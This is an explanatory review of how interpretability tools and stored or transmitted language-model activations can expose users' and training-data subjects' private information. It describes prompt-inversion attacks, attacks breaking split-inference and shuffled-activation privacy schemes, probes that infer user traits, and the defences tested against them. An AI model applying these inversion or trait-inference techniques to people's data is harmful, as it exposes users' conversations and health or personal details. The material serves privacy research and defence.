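# Interpretability tools as a privacy risk to users and training-data subjects

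## What interpretability tools read, and whose data they can expose

To learn how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, interpretability researchers examine and alter the numbers it computes along the way. In a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, those numbers derive from text that people wrote. Some of that text is what a user has just typed, but far more of it is the model's training data, which can include phone numbers and other personal details. A tool that explains a model can therefore also reveal information about people. How much it reveals depends on what the tool reads and what the person using it could already see.

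### From text to activations and weights

A language model handles text as tokens, small units that may be words, parts of words or characters (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*). In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each token starts out as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network (an MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and most interpretability tools read it, as Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent*, which describes software for reading models in live use. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability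 for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a model that generates text, each vector can contain information only from its own token and the ones before it. In the message "My daughter starts chemotherapy on Monday", the vector at "Monday" can therefore contain information from the whole sentence. By the middle layers, it may encode that the writer is a parent and that the subject is cancer, although neither word appears. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers produces 480 million of these numbers for a thousand-token conversation. The numbers are lost when the computation ends unless somebody saves them.

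Weights are the fixed numbers that determine how each layer updates the vector. The developer sets them by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to make the real next token more probable. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on a smaller, more specialised collection of text. Smith and colleagues consider these collections more likely to be private.

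In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) count a text as memorized to the extent that the model can compress it further than general knowledge of language would allow. They exclude general knowledge because a model that correctly completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have learned arithmetic without ever seeing the question. To isolate memorization, they trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits memorized per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any they trained, could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so its weights could hold at most about one part in two thousand of it. That fraction is an average across all the text, however, and Smith and colleagues report that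 unusual texts, which often contain private information, are the most vulnerable to memorization.

### Four tools

A linear probe is the simplest of the tools. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose a probe is to detect whether a user is retired, and activations have only three numbers. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.82. Somebody has to choose w and b beforehand by fitting them to activations with known answers, here from users known to be retired or not. Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic, to learn what a model's layers represent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces their more recent use as cheap safety monitors.

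A sparse autoencoder learns, without labelled data, a large set of directions called a feature dictionary, and rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few of them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this in two general steps. An encoder computes z = f(W_e h + b_e), a list far longer than h in which training keeps nearly every entry at or close to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation, in the common linear version as ĥ = W_d z + b_d, and training penalises the difference between ĥ and h. As a toy example, suppose h = (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The sparse answer is 5 times (0.6, 0.8), which uses one feature, whereas 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1) uses two. A researcher would then try to name the active feature, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The name is an interpretation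 and can be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early demonstration that such features are easier to interpret than the alternatives then available.

Steering changes activations, while the other tools only read them. As the model runs, it replaces h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains v by subtracting the activation for a prompt such as "hate" from the activation for "love". *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) subtracts averages taken over sets of responses. In the retirement example, adding v = (0, 1, 0) with α = 3 turns h into (2, 2, 0.5), and the probe's score rises from 1.5 to 3. The model may then write as if to a retired person, but steering is unreliable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors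 in Language Models* (2026) studies its failures.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and add a question, for example whether the sentiment is positive, given three activations from a film review. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a verbalizer that writes a free description without being asked a question. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that let it do so accurately. Verbalizers are the most convenient of the four tools for someone who wants to learn about a user, since they need neither labelled examples nor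 a dictionary to search.

This kind of tool is also the most likely to make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers make false statements about the input at a substantial rate. They were right more often about general themes than about particulars. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, a verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A confident false statement about a person does a different kind of harm from exposing true information about them.

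### Users and training-data subjects

These tools can expose data about both users and training-data subjects. A user's data is in the prompt, and so in the activations the model computes from it, as is the data of anyone the user writes about, such as the daughter in the example above. A training-data subject is someone whose data was in the training text, whether or not they have ever used the model. Their data is in the weights to the extent that the model memorized it. Deleting a conversation and any activations saved from it protects the user but not the training-data subject, and withholding the weights from the public does little for a user whose activations are stored on a server.

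When a prompt mentions a person, the resulting activations may carry facts about that person that came from the model's weights rather than the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues applied their verbalizer to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the prompt, but the verbalizer named it in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It could also recover biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. The same person can also be both a user and a training-data subject, for instance when a company trains on its users' conversations.

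### Added risk

A tool's added privacy risk is what someone can learn with it beyond what the text or ordinary prompting would already reveal, and this is the useful measure. A probe that predicts occupation with 90% accuracy may add little if the user has already mentioned the hospital ward where she works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer revealed users' gender and occupation where the context allowed an inference, but they note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the same tests.

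For users there is a mathematical reason to expect as much. With fixed weights, an activation is a function of the text. Write T for a trait such as occupation, S for the text and R for the activations. The data-processing inequality of information theory then states that

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practical terms, anyone who holds the text and the weights can run the model, compute R and do whatever an observer of R could do. Activations therefore contain nothing about a user that the text and weights together do not. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go a step further. If no two sentences ever produce the same activations, which they regard as a mild assumption, the function has an inverse and the two sides are equal. The argument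 is reassuring for a user whose text the observer already holds. It is the opposite for a user whose text the observer was never meant to have, since it implies that inversion, the reconstruction of text from activations, is possible in principle.

The inequality ignores the effort needed to extract information, a well-known weakness that Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the plain one for someone with unlimited computing power, but that doesn't help anyone else. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this point by measuring information for an observer who learns from limited data. The inequality fails under this measure, because processing a text can make it more informative. Similarly, *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the usable information in a representation beyond a chosen baseline, which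 is close to a formal version of added risk.

Results can look less impressive when compared with a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues tested how much the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, reveal about the grammar of a sentence in eleven languages, compared with simple word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT's activations did better in only five languages. For the grammatical links between words, the largest improvement was 12%, in English. Some of the estimated improvements were negative, which is impossible in theory, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. A small measured difference between a privacy attack and its baseline calls for similar caution.

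Activations thus matter for a user's privacy mainly in three situations: when the text no longer exists, when the observer is not allowed to see it, and when there is too much of it to read. The third matters because activations can be monitored with little extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and reuses computation the model has already done. Running it on one extra processor cut the system's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, whereas having a second language model read every step would often be too slow and expensive. The monitor looks for misuse, but with different labels the same method could sort every user by age or state of health. Verbalizers are harder to use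 at this scale. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, which is too many to cover every token of a long transcript.

The inequality also applies to weights, which are a function of the training text and the training procedure. But this offers training-data subjects little reassurance, because an observer usually does not have the training text. White-box access to the weights can then expose personal data the observer could not otherwise see. Ordinary prompting can already extract some memorized text, so the added risk from an internal tool is what it extracts beyond that.

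### Observers and levels of access

The added privacy risk depends on who uses the tool as much as on the tool itself. The same probe may reveal a great deal about a user to a contractor who receives only the activations, but almost nothing new to a company that keeps the user's transcripts.

| Observer | What the observer usually holds | Who is most exposed | Baseline for added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
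| Operator of the model | Weights, live activations, often the users' text | Users | Reading the text, or having a language model read it |
| Outside evaluator | Outputs; sometimes weights and activations for test prompts | Training-data subjects | Ordinary prompting |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | All weights, and activations for their own prompts | Training-data subjects | Ordinary prompting |
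| Third party that computes on or stores activations | Activations from other people's prompts | Users | Whatever the third party knows without them |

How much an operator exposes its users depends partly on what data it chooses to keep. Khatri's software, for example, logs the shape of each activation but not its values, and by default it removes prompt text from the reports it sends to other systems. Outside evaluators have mostly had little access to model internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that companies often restrict these evaluators to querying a model and examining its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the same month, likewise calls access to internals highly limited.

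People who download open weights face no such restriction, and they don't have to build their own tools. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides feature dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. They do not get other users' activations. Third parties can receive those in other ways, for instance when a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends the result to a server to run the rest. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examined this setup for images and biometric data, using activations in which most entries were zero. Most of the leakage, including that of identity, came from the positions of the non-zero entries rather than their values. Language models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that an activation is safe because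 most of its entries are zero.

Access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers define these terms differently. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as any limited view of the internals, which may include some activations, and white-box access as access to the full system. For privacy, it is more useful to separate observers who see internal numbers from those who do not, so here grey-box access means outputs together with token probabilities, and white-box access means weights and activations. A third party may hold activations without weights, which limits what it can do with them. Under structured access, outsiders run approved analyses on a model that stays under its host's control, so they can obtain white-box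 results without a copy of the weights.

### Measuring success

Most privacy attacks produce a score, which counts as a yes if it is above a chosen threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at one threshold. It is the share of positive cases the attack finds when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags a given share of negative cases, say 0.1%.

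An attack's average accuracy can be a poor measure of how badly it exposes individuals. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first completely breaches the privacy of one person in a thousand, with an AUC barely above 0.5, while the second is practically useless. They also tested a real attack that guessed an item was in an image classifier's training data if the classifier predicted it well. This attack was 60% accurate, where random guessing would give 50%, but it found none of the training items at a false-positive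 rate of 0.1%.

Low false-positive rates matter even more when few of the people tested are in the data. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1,000 were in a medical training set, with a test that finds half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 500 people correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so fewer than one in twenty of the people flagged were in the training set. A test can also score well because of differences in the text alone, for example when the training items are all older than the comparison items. Researchers check for this with a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the text and has no access to the model.

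## Recovering a user's text from stored activations

A company that wants to study how people use its model could save the activations from their conversations and delete the text. An employee who opened the log would see only numbers. This protects users only if nobody can turn the numbers back into text, and since 2025 several research groups have shown ways to do that. An attacker who has the model's weights and an activation for every token can usually recover a short prompt in minutes on a single graphics card. Recovery is harder when the log stores less or the weights are secret, but it often still works.

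The size of an activation suggests why a user's text can be recovered from it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The model's activation for that token at a single layer has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. That is plenty of room for the token and for traces of the text before it.

### Different prompts give different activations

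Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, the function from a prompt to the activation of its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations. If two prompts shared an activation, nobody could tell from it which one the user had typed. The result holds even though some steps inside a transformer discard information when taken alone. Normalization, for example, rescales a vector and so loses its original length.

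The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The model's operations must be real-analytic, which roughly means very smooth, and common choices such as the GELU function qualify. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. Ordinary training meets these conditions. Someone could still deliberately build a model for which the theorem's conclusion fails, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, the vector that represents a token as it enters the model.

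The proof starts from two different prompts, s and s′. Write θ for the weights and r for the activation of the last token, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0. Because D is a real-analytic function of the weights, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, the polynomial x² − 3x + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random real number will be neither. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out a D that is zero everywhere by constructing a single set of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, these weights make an attention step carry that token's identity to the last position. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. Training preserves this result because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into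 one without. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

A theorem of this kind does not guarantee any minimum distance between activations, and an attacker could not use a difference that appears only in the twentieth decimal place. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their collision threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared what they counted as more than 343 billion pairs per model. Neither GPT-2 Small nor Gemma3-1B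 produced a collision.

### Searching one token at a time

Because activations are unique to each prompt, an attacker with the model's weights can use them to recover the prompt one token at a time. Under causal attention, no token draws on later ones, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The attacker can compute that activation for every token in the vocabulary and see which one matches. With the first token known, the same comparison identifies the second, and so on. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token prompt takes at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 checks, and each further token adds at most 50,000 more. Testing whole prompts would be impractical, since there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of ten tokens.

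Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, recovered prompts from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their attacker has the model's weights and every token's activations at a known layer, and finds each token by running candidates through the model and comparing activations. The same calculation gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so they accepted close matches instead of requiring exact ones. They used a language model to try likely tokens first, which reduced the average number of candidates per position to about 100 and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes. In tests on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at each of six layers, they recovered every prompt from Gemma and at least 99.7% from Llama, even at layer 26.

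Nikolaou and colleagues' own algorithm, SipIt, uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try, and is guaranteed to find the exact text under the theorem's assumptions. They tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of which were random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour.

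A slower method shows which words are easiest to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked with GPT-2 Small and assumed the attacker had its weights and last-layer activations. They adjusted an artificial embedding for each position until the model reproduced the stored activation, then looked for the nearest real token. This exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token extracts from web pages. With more adjustment steps and a longer list of candidates, the rate rose to 97.5% on 200 extracts. SipIt recovered 100% of a comparable set and was more than 25 times faster. The errors were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were almost always right. The exact-match rate understates the exposure because a message with one wrong article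 counts as a failure even if the diagnosis in it is right.

Attackers can also check a reconstruction without the original text, by running it through the model and comparing its activations with the stored ones. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones. Errors from inversion are therefore much easier to detect than false statements about a user from activation verbalizers.

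If an attacker has the model's weights and a complete log of activations, storing activations instead of conversations mostly just makes the text less convenient to read. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that data-protection duties should be the same for both, but their technical result does not settle that legal question. A casual reader would need the weights and some programming skill to recover text from the log. An attacker who only wants to know a user's age or state of health may not need to recover the text.

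### Incomplete and rounded logs

The injectivity theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. If a log keeps only the last token's activation, rounding means that some different prompts must share the same vector. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3.1-8B can produce at most 2^65,536 different vectors at a given layer, while the number of possible prompts grows by a factor of nearly 2^17 with every token. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than vectors. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, however, and the count gives no reason to expect that two messages people would write will share a vector. The count is also irrelevant to a log that keeps every token's activation, because each vector then only has to distinguish among the 128,000 candidates for one position.

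Moderate rounding does not stop SipIt's search either. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt finds the exact text if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. If those candidates are 0.1 apart, for example, an error of 0.04 leaves the true token as the best match. They also rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. SipIt recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the weights is not quite the same as rounding the saved activations, but the error bound applies to both.

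Discarding most positions helps more, because a log with only the last token's activation gives the token-by-token search nothing to start from. The theorem implies that the full prompt is recoverable in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work. The theorem does not cover an average over all positions. Neither limit proves that such logs are safe, since attackers do not always need the exact text. Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to write out a text from its sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence. Keeping only the few active entries of a feature dictionary also discards information, but those entries have their own privacy risks.

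### Deep layers, long prompts and secret weights

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea that activations from deep layers are safer because they represent abstract meaning rather than exact words. The attackers it considers include one directly relevant to interpretability, a safety auditor who is allowed to read activations to detect factual errors or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and who secretly keeps them.

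When the attacker has the model's weights, Dong and colleagues' method adjusts all of the prompt's embeddings together until the model reproduces the target activations, then converts each embedding to the nearest token. For deep layers, it builds the embeddings from a few thousand basis vectors to keep the calculation stable. On 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, it recovered 52.6% exactly from layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, 31.7% from layer 16 and 4.0% from layer 32, the last layer. The decline seems to come more from the difficulty of the search than from lost information, since Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly everything from layer 26 of a similar model by searching for one token at a time.

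Long prompts were also vulnerable. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest messages from each of two health datasets and reconstructed them from the activations of Llama-3-8B's middle layer. With the best settings, the reconstructions averaged about 97 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens found. Every reconstruction of a long message contained at least one error, and one medical consultation of 4,112 tokens scored 87. The method tends to replace words with others that have similar embeddings. For example, in a message about a quarrel over childcare, it produced "boyfriend" where the writer had used "friend" as part of a longer word. A reader would understand nearly everything but could be misled about an important detail.

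An auditor without a model's weights can send the model its own prompts, record the resulting activations, and train a second model to translate activations into text. Dong and colleagues trained such an inverter on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts. It reached an F1 of up to 81.6 on prompts of around a thousand tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, its F1 was 90.8 on mental-health messages but only 60.4 on coding problems, which resembled its training data less. The method that uses the weights tends to insert stray words from other languages. The inverter's output reads fluently but can leave out whole sentences, so it may be more misleading.

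The attacker may not know which model or layer produced a log. The length of the vectors helps narrow down the model, since Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584. An attacker who can query the model can learn more. Dong and colleagues trained small networks that could tell almost perfectly which of three model families an activation came from, including activations from fine-tuned and merged versions. Knowing the family was less useful for inversion. When they imitated a medical version of Llama-3 with the public original and inverted activations through the imitation, the F1 on mental-health messages was 43 at best. An unknown layer is a smaller obstacle, because an attacker with the weights can try all 32.

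Dong and colleagues then tested defences against the trained inverter, measuring how useful the model remained with a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits barely affected the attack. Adding random noise to the embeddings stopped it only when the noise was strong enough to reduce the exam score to chance. They also set randomly chosen entries of the activations to zero, and report that reconstructions kept a similarity score above 70 even when the exam score fell to chance. However, a similarity score above 70 does not show that much of the text leaked, because reconstructions in another of their tests had a similarity of 77 but an F1 of only 28.

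Dong and colleagues' differential-privacy defence limits the size of the activations and adds random noise before releasing them. It guarantees that changing the prompt multiplies the probability of any released result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 5,000 they found only a mild loss in exam score, but the inverter worked as well as it did without noise, as expected, since a factor of e^5,000 is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. As they reduced the noise, the text became recoverable before the model became useful again. The attack that uses the weights failed at every noise level they tried. A defence that withstands one attack may therefore fail against another, and an operator who tests only with the attack that works best on undefended activations could be using the wrong attack.

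### Split inference

Split inference lets small devices use large models by running the first layers on the user's device and the rest on a server. The server receives an activation for every token, which is the easiest kind of log to invert. Split inference can therefore expose a user's text, even though its designers often present it as good for privacy because the text never leaves the device.

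*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studies systems in which volunteers each host some of a language model's layers. The attackers know only the layers they host, but can send their own prompts. The attack works because an activation depends much more on its own token than on earlier ones. When Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat, the activations after the first layer differed far more at the animal's name than at any later word. A classifier can therefore guess each token separately, so a wrong guess does not affect the others. With unlimited queries and other text to train on, accuracy was above 90% on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. With few queries and no such text, it was typically above 50%.

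Fan, Wang and colleagues' *What Does the Server See?* (2026) assumes that the server has all the weights, including those on the user's device. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts the embeddings of the whole prompt at once, much as Dong and colleagues do but without the restriction to basis vectors. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion, with the first five layers on the device. On questions from patients to doctors, 99.9% of the tokens it produced for the largest Qwen3 model were correct, and it found 99.5% of the original tokens. For the smallest Falcon3 model, the figures were 96.8% and 92.1%. Luo and colleagues' method reached only 43% on Qwen3-8B in the same study, so its accuracy above 90% elsewhere may not carry over to other models and settings.

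Running more layers on the device gave some protection. With half of the activation entries set to zero, the share of tokens recovered correctly from the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 99.8% with two layers on the device to 77.7% with seven. Adding random noise worked only when it also made the answers much worse. The noise level that reduced the attack's success rate to about 4% on general questions also cut the average rating of the answers from 3.2 to 0.5 out of 4.

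Fan and colleagues propose a more selective defence, PriPert. A small change to an activation can cause a large error in the reconstructed text or hardly any, depending on the direction of the change. PriPert estimates which entries in the activation most affect this error and sets the others to zero, while ordinary sparsification removes the entries closest to zero. The table compares the two methods for Qwen3-30B on general questions. The quality ratings are averages of accuracy and completeness scores, which another language model gave on a scale from 0 to 4.

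| Entries set to zero | Correct tokens, ordinary sparsification | Correct tokens, PriPert | Answer quality, ordinary sparsification | Answer quality, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 92.7% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.1% | 74.0% | 2.73 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 47.8% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.9% | 26.3% | 1.78 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.8% | 19.5% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

PriPert is clearly better on both counts, but it does not make the activations safe. At the 50% setting, nearly half of the recovered tokens are still correct, and these may well include sensitive ones, because Fan and colleagues found medical terms easier to recover than everyday vocabulary. The defence also took 4.4 seconds per thousand tokens on a powerful graphics card, about four times as long as ordinary sparsification, and it would be slower on a phone. An inverter trained on activations that PriPert has already altered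 would be a harder test, because Dong and colleagues' trained inverter worked well despite noise.

Some designs keep the last layers on the device too, so that the server does not receive the reply as text. The server still has the activations that enter and leave its part of the model. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack that combines these two sets to reconstruct the prompt and the reply. The reply can be just as revealing as the prompt, for instance when it restates a user's symptoms and names a likely illness.

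### Shuffled activations

Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, offers stronger protection by letting several parties run a model together without any of them seeing the input. However, it is thousands of times slower than ordinary use, largely because of a transformer's nonlinear steps. Several groups therefore proposed a compromise in which one party computes those steps on unencrypted activations whose entries have been shuffled into a secret random order. *PermLLM* (2024) reported taking three seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters "at a negligible privacy cost", but acknowledged that its security rested on a non-standard assumption about random permutations.

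An attacker can recover text from shuffled activations without finding the original order of the values. Shuffling seemed secure because 4,096 numbers have more than 10^13,000 possible orders, but it leaves the values themselves unchanged. For example, (3, −1, 2) and its shuffled version (2, 3, −1) both give (−1, 2, 3) when sorted. An attacker can therefore compare activations in a way that ignores order and carry on with the token-by-token search. Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery from three kinds of shuffling on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. According to *Cascade*, a post by the researchers' company, Ritual, this broke the published schemes PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. Some of these schemes came with theoretical arguments for their security, which Thomas and colleagues say do not apply to language models.

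Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, propose a replacement protocol called Cascade, which divides the tokens of a prompt among several computers. No computer receives the activations of the whole prompt, so the attacker lacks the unbroken sequence that the search needs. They report that Cascade withstood their own attack and earlier ones while remaining efficient. Its protection presumably depends on the computers not pooling what they receive, since together they would hold all the activations. The evidence for its security is analysis and resistance to known attacks, which is weaker than a cryptographic proof.

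Shuffling has since failed in a second setting. A server that runs a language model keeps a KV cache, which stores the vectors attention has computed from each earlier token's activation so that they needn't be recomputed. Operators therefore keep an activation log whether or not they do interpretability research. A defence called KV-Cloak shuffles this cache. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that uses an input of one token repeated. There are b! possible orders for b items, but identical inputs make most of these look the same and can leave as few as b distinguishable cases, which for 16 items means 16 instead of about 21 trillion. One calibration with such an input was enough to recover all the tokens, though not their order, from eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The attack then reconstructed text close in meaning to the original and ranked the correct sensitive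 value first 97.5% of the time.

### Activations exchanged during training

Decentralized training also exposes the people in the training data. When participants lack the hardware to train a model alone, each holds some of its layers and passes activations to the next computer. The activations are computed from training text, which may belong to another participant, such as a hospital that contributes its records. Anyone who receives them is in a similar position to the server in split inference. Fan and colleagues cite earlier attacks on split training in which the server trained a network to reconstruct private inputs, but Luo and colleagues note that this work dealt with images.

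In principle, text should be no harder to recover during training, since the injectivity theorem holds after any finite number of training steps. But the weights change as training proceeds, so an attacker would need the weights from when the activations were saved, or an inverter that still works after the weights have shifted. A participant who saves activations during training can try to invert every text that passes through the model, including text it will never memorize. By contrast, a finished model can store only a small fraction of its training text, and an outsider must find a way to extract it.

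## Inferring a user's traits from activations

A probe or an activation verbalizer can estimate a user's age, income or health directly from activations, without reconstructing the conversation, even when the user never mentioned the trait. These estimates are often better than chance, but a language model that reads the conversation can usually make them too, so the added risk is smaller than the reported accuracies suggest. Wrong estimates are also a concern, because they can change how a model or its operator treats someone.

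### Stated, inferable, represented and true traits

Suppose a wealthy woman of 70 asks a chatbot for the cheapest train to her grandson's university. She has stated that she has a grandson, and a reader could infer from this that she is probably over 50. The model's activations might represent her as poor because she wrote "cheapest", and the model might then leave first-class tickets out of its answer. Neither the text nor the activations would show that she is actually rich and dislikes waste.

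A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as the right answer. If the study used what users stated about themselves, the probe may only be detecting a word they wrote. A probe can also match the model's representation of a user, and so help explain the model's behaviour, while still being wrong about the person.

The traits a model represents a user as having are hard to check because they aren't recorded anywhere in readable form. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, infer them from the model's answers and call the result a revealed belief. They ask the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the trait, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and use a second model to judge what the answers assume about the user. If the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the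 user lives in Japan. A good reading of the activations should match this belief, and changing the activations should change the model's answers accordingly.

A model's activations can contain more information about a user than its answers to questions about that user. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, steering a model's activations towards the user's true age group made the model's reports of the user's age more accurate, and steering away from it made them less accurate.

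### TalkTuner

An early demonstration is TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displays the model's apparent estimates of the user and lets the user change them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built it on Meta's open-weight model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with the users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user played an assigned role, such as a man or someone with a low income. They fitted linear probes to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

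The researchers also asked GPT-4 to identify each role from the text, to check that the conversations fitted their labels. The table compares GPT-4's agreement with the labels to the accuracy of the best probes. The last column shows how often steering worked. For each trait, the researchers used 30 questions and steered the model towards two contrasting kinds of user, and GPT-4 had to tell which answer belonged to which kind.

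| Trait | Categories | Conversations | Best probe accuracy | GPT-4's agreement, from text | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 96% | Not reported | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 97% | 95% | 97% |

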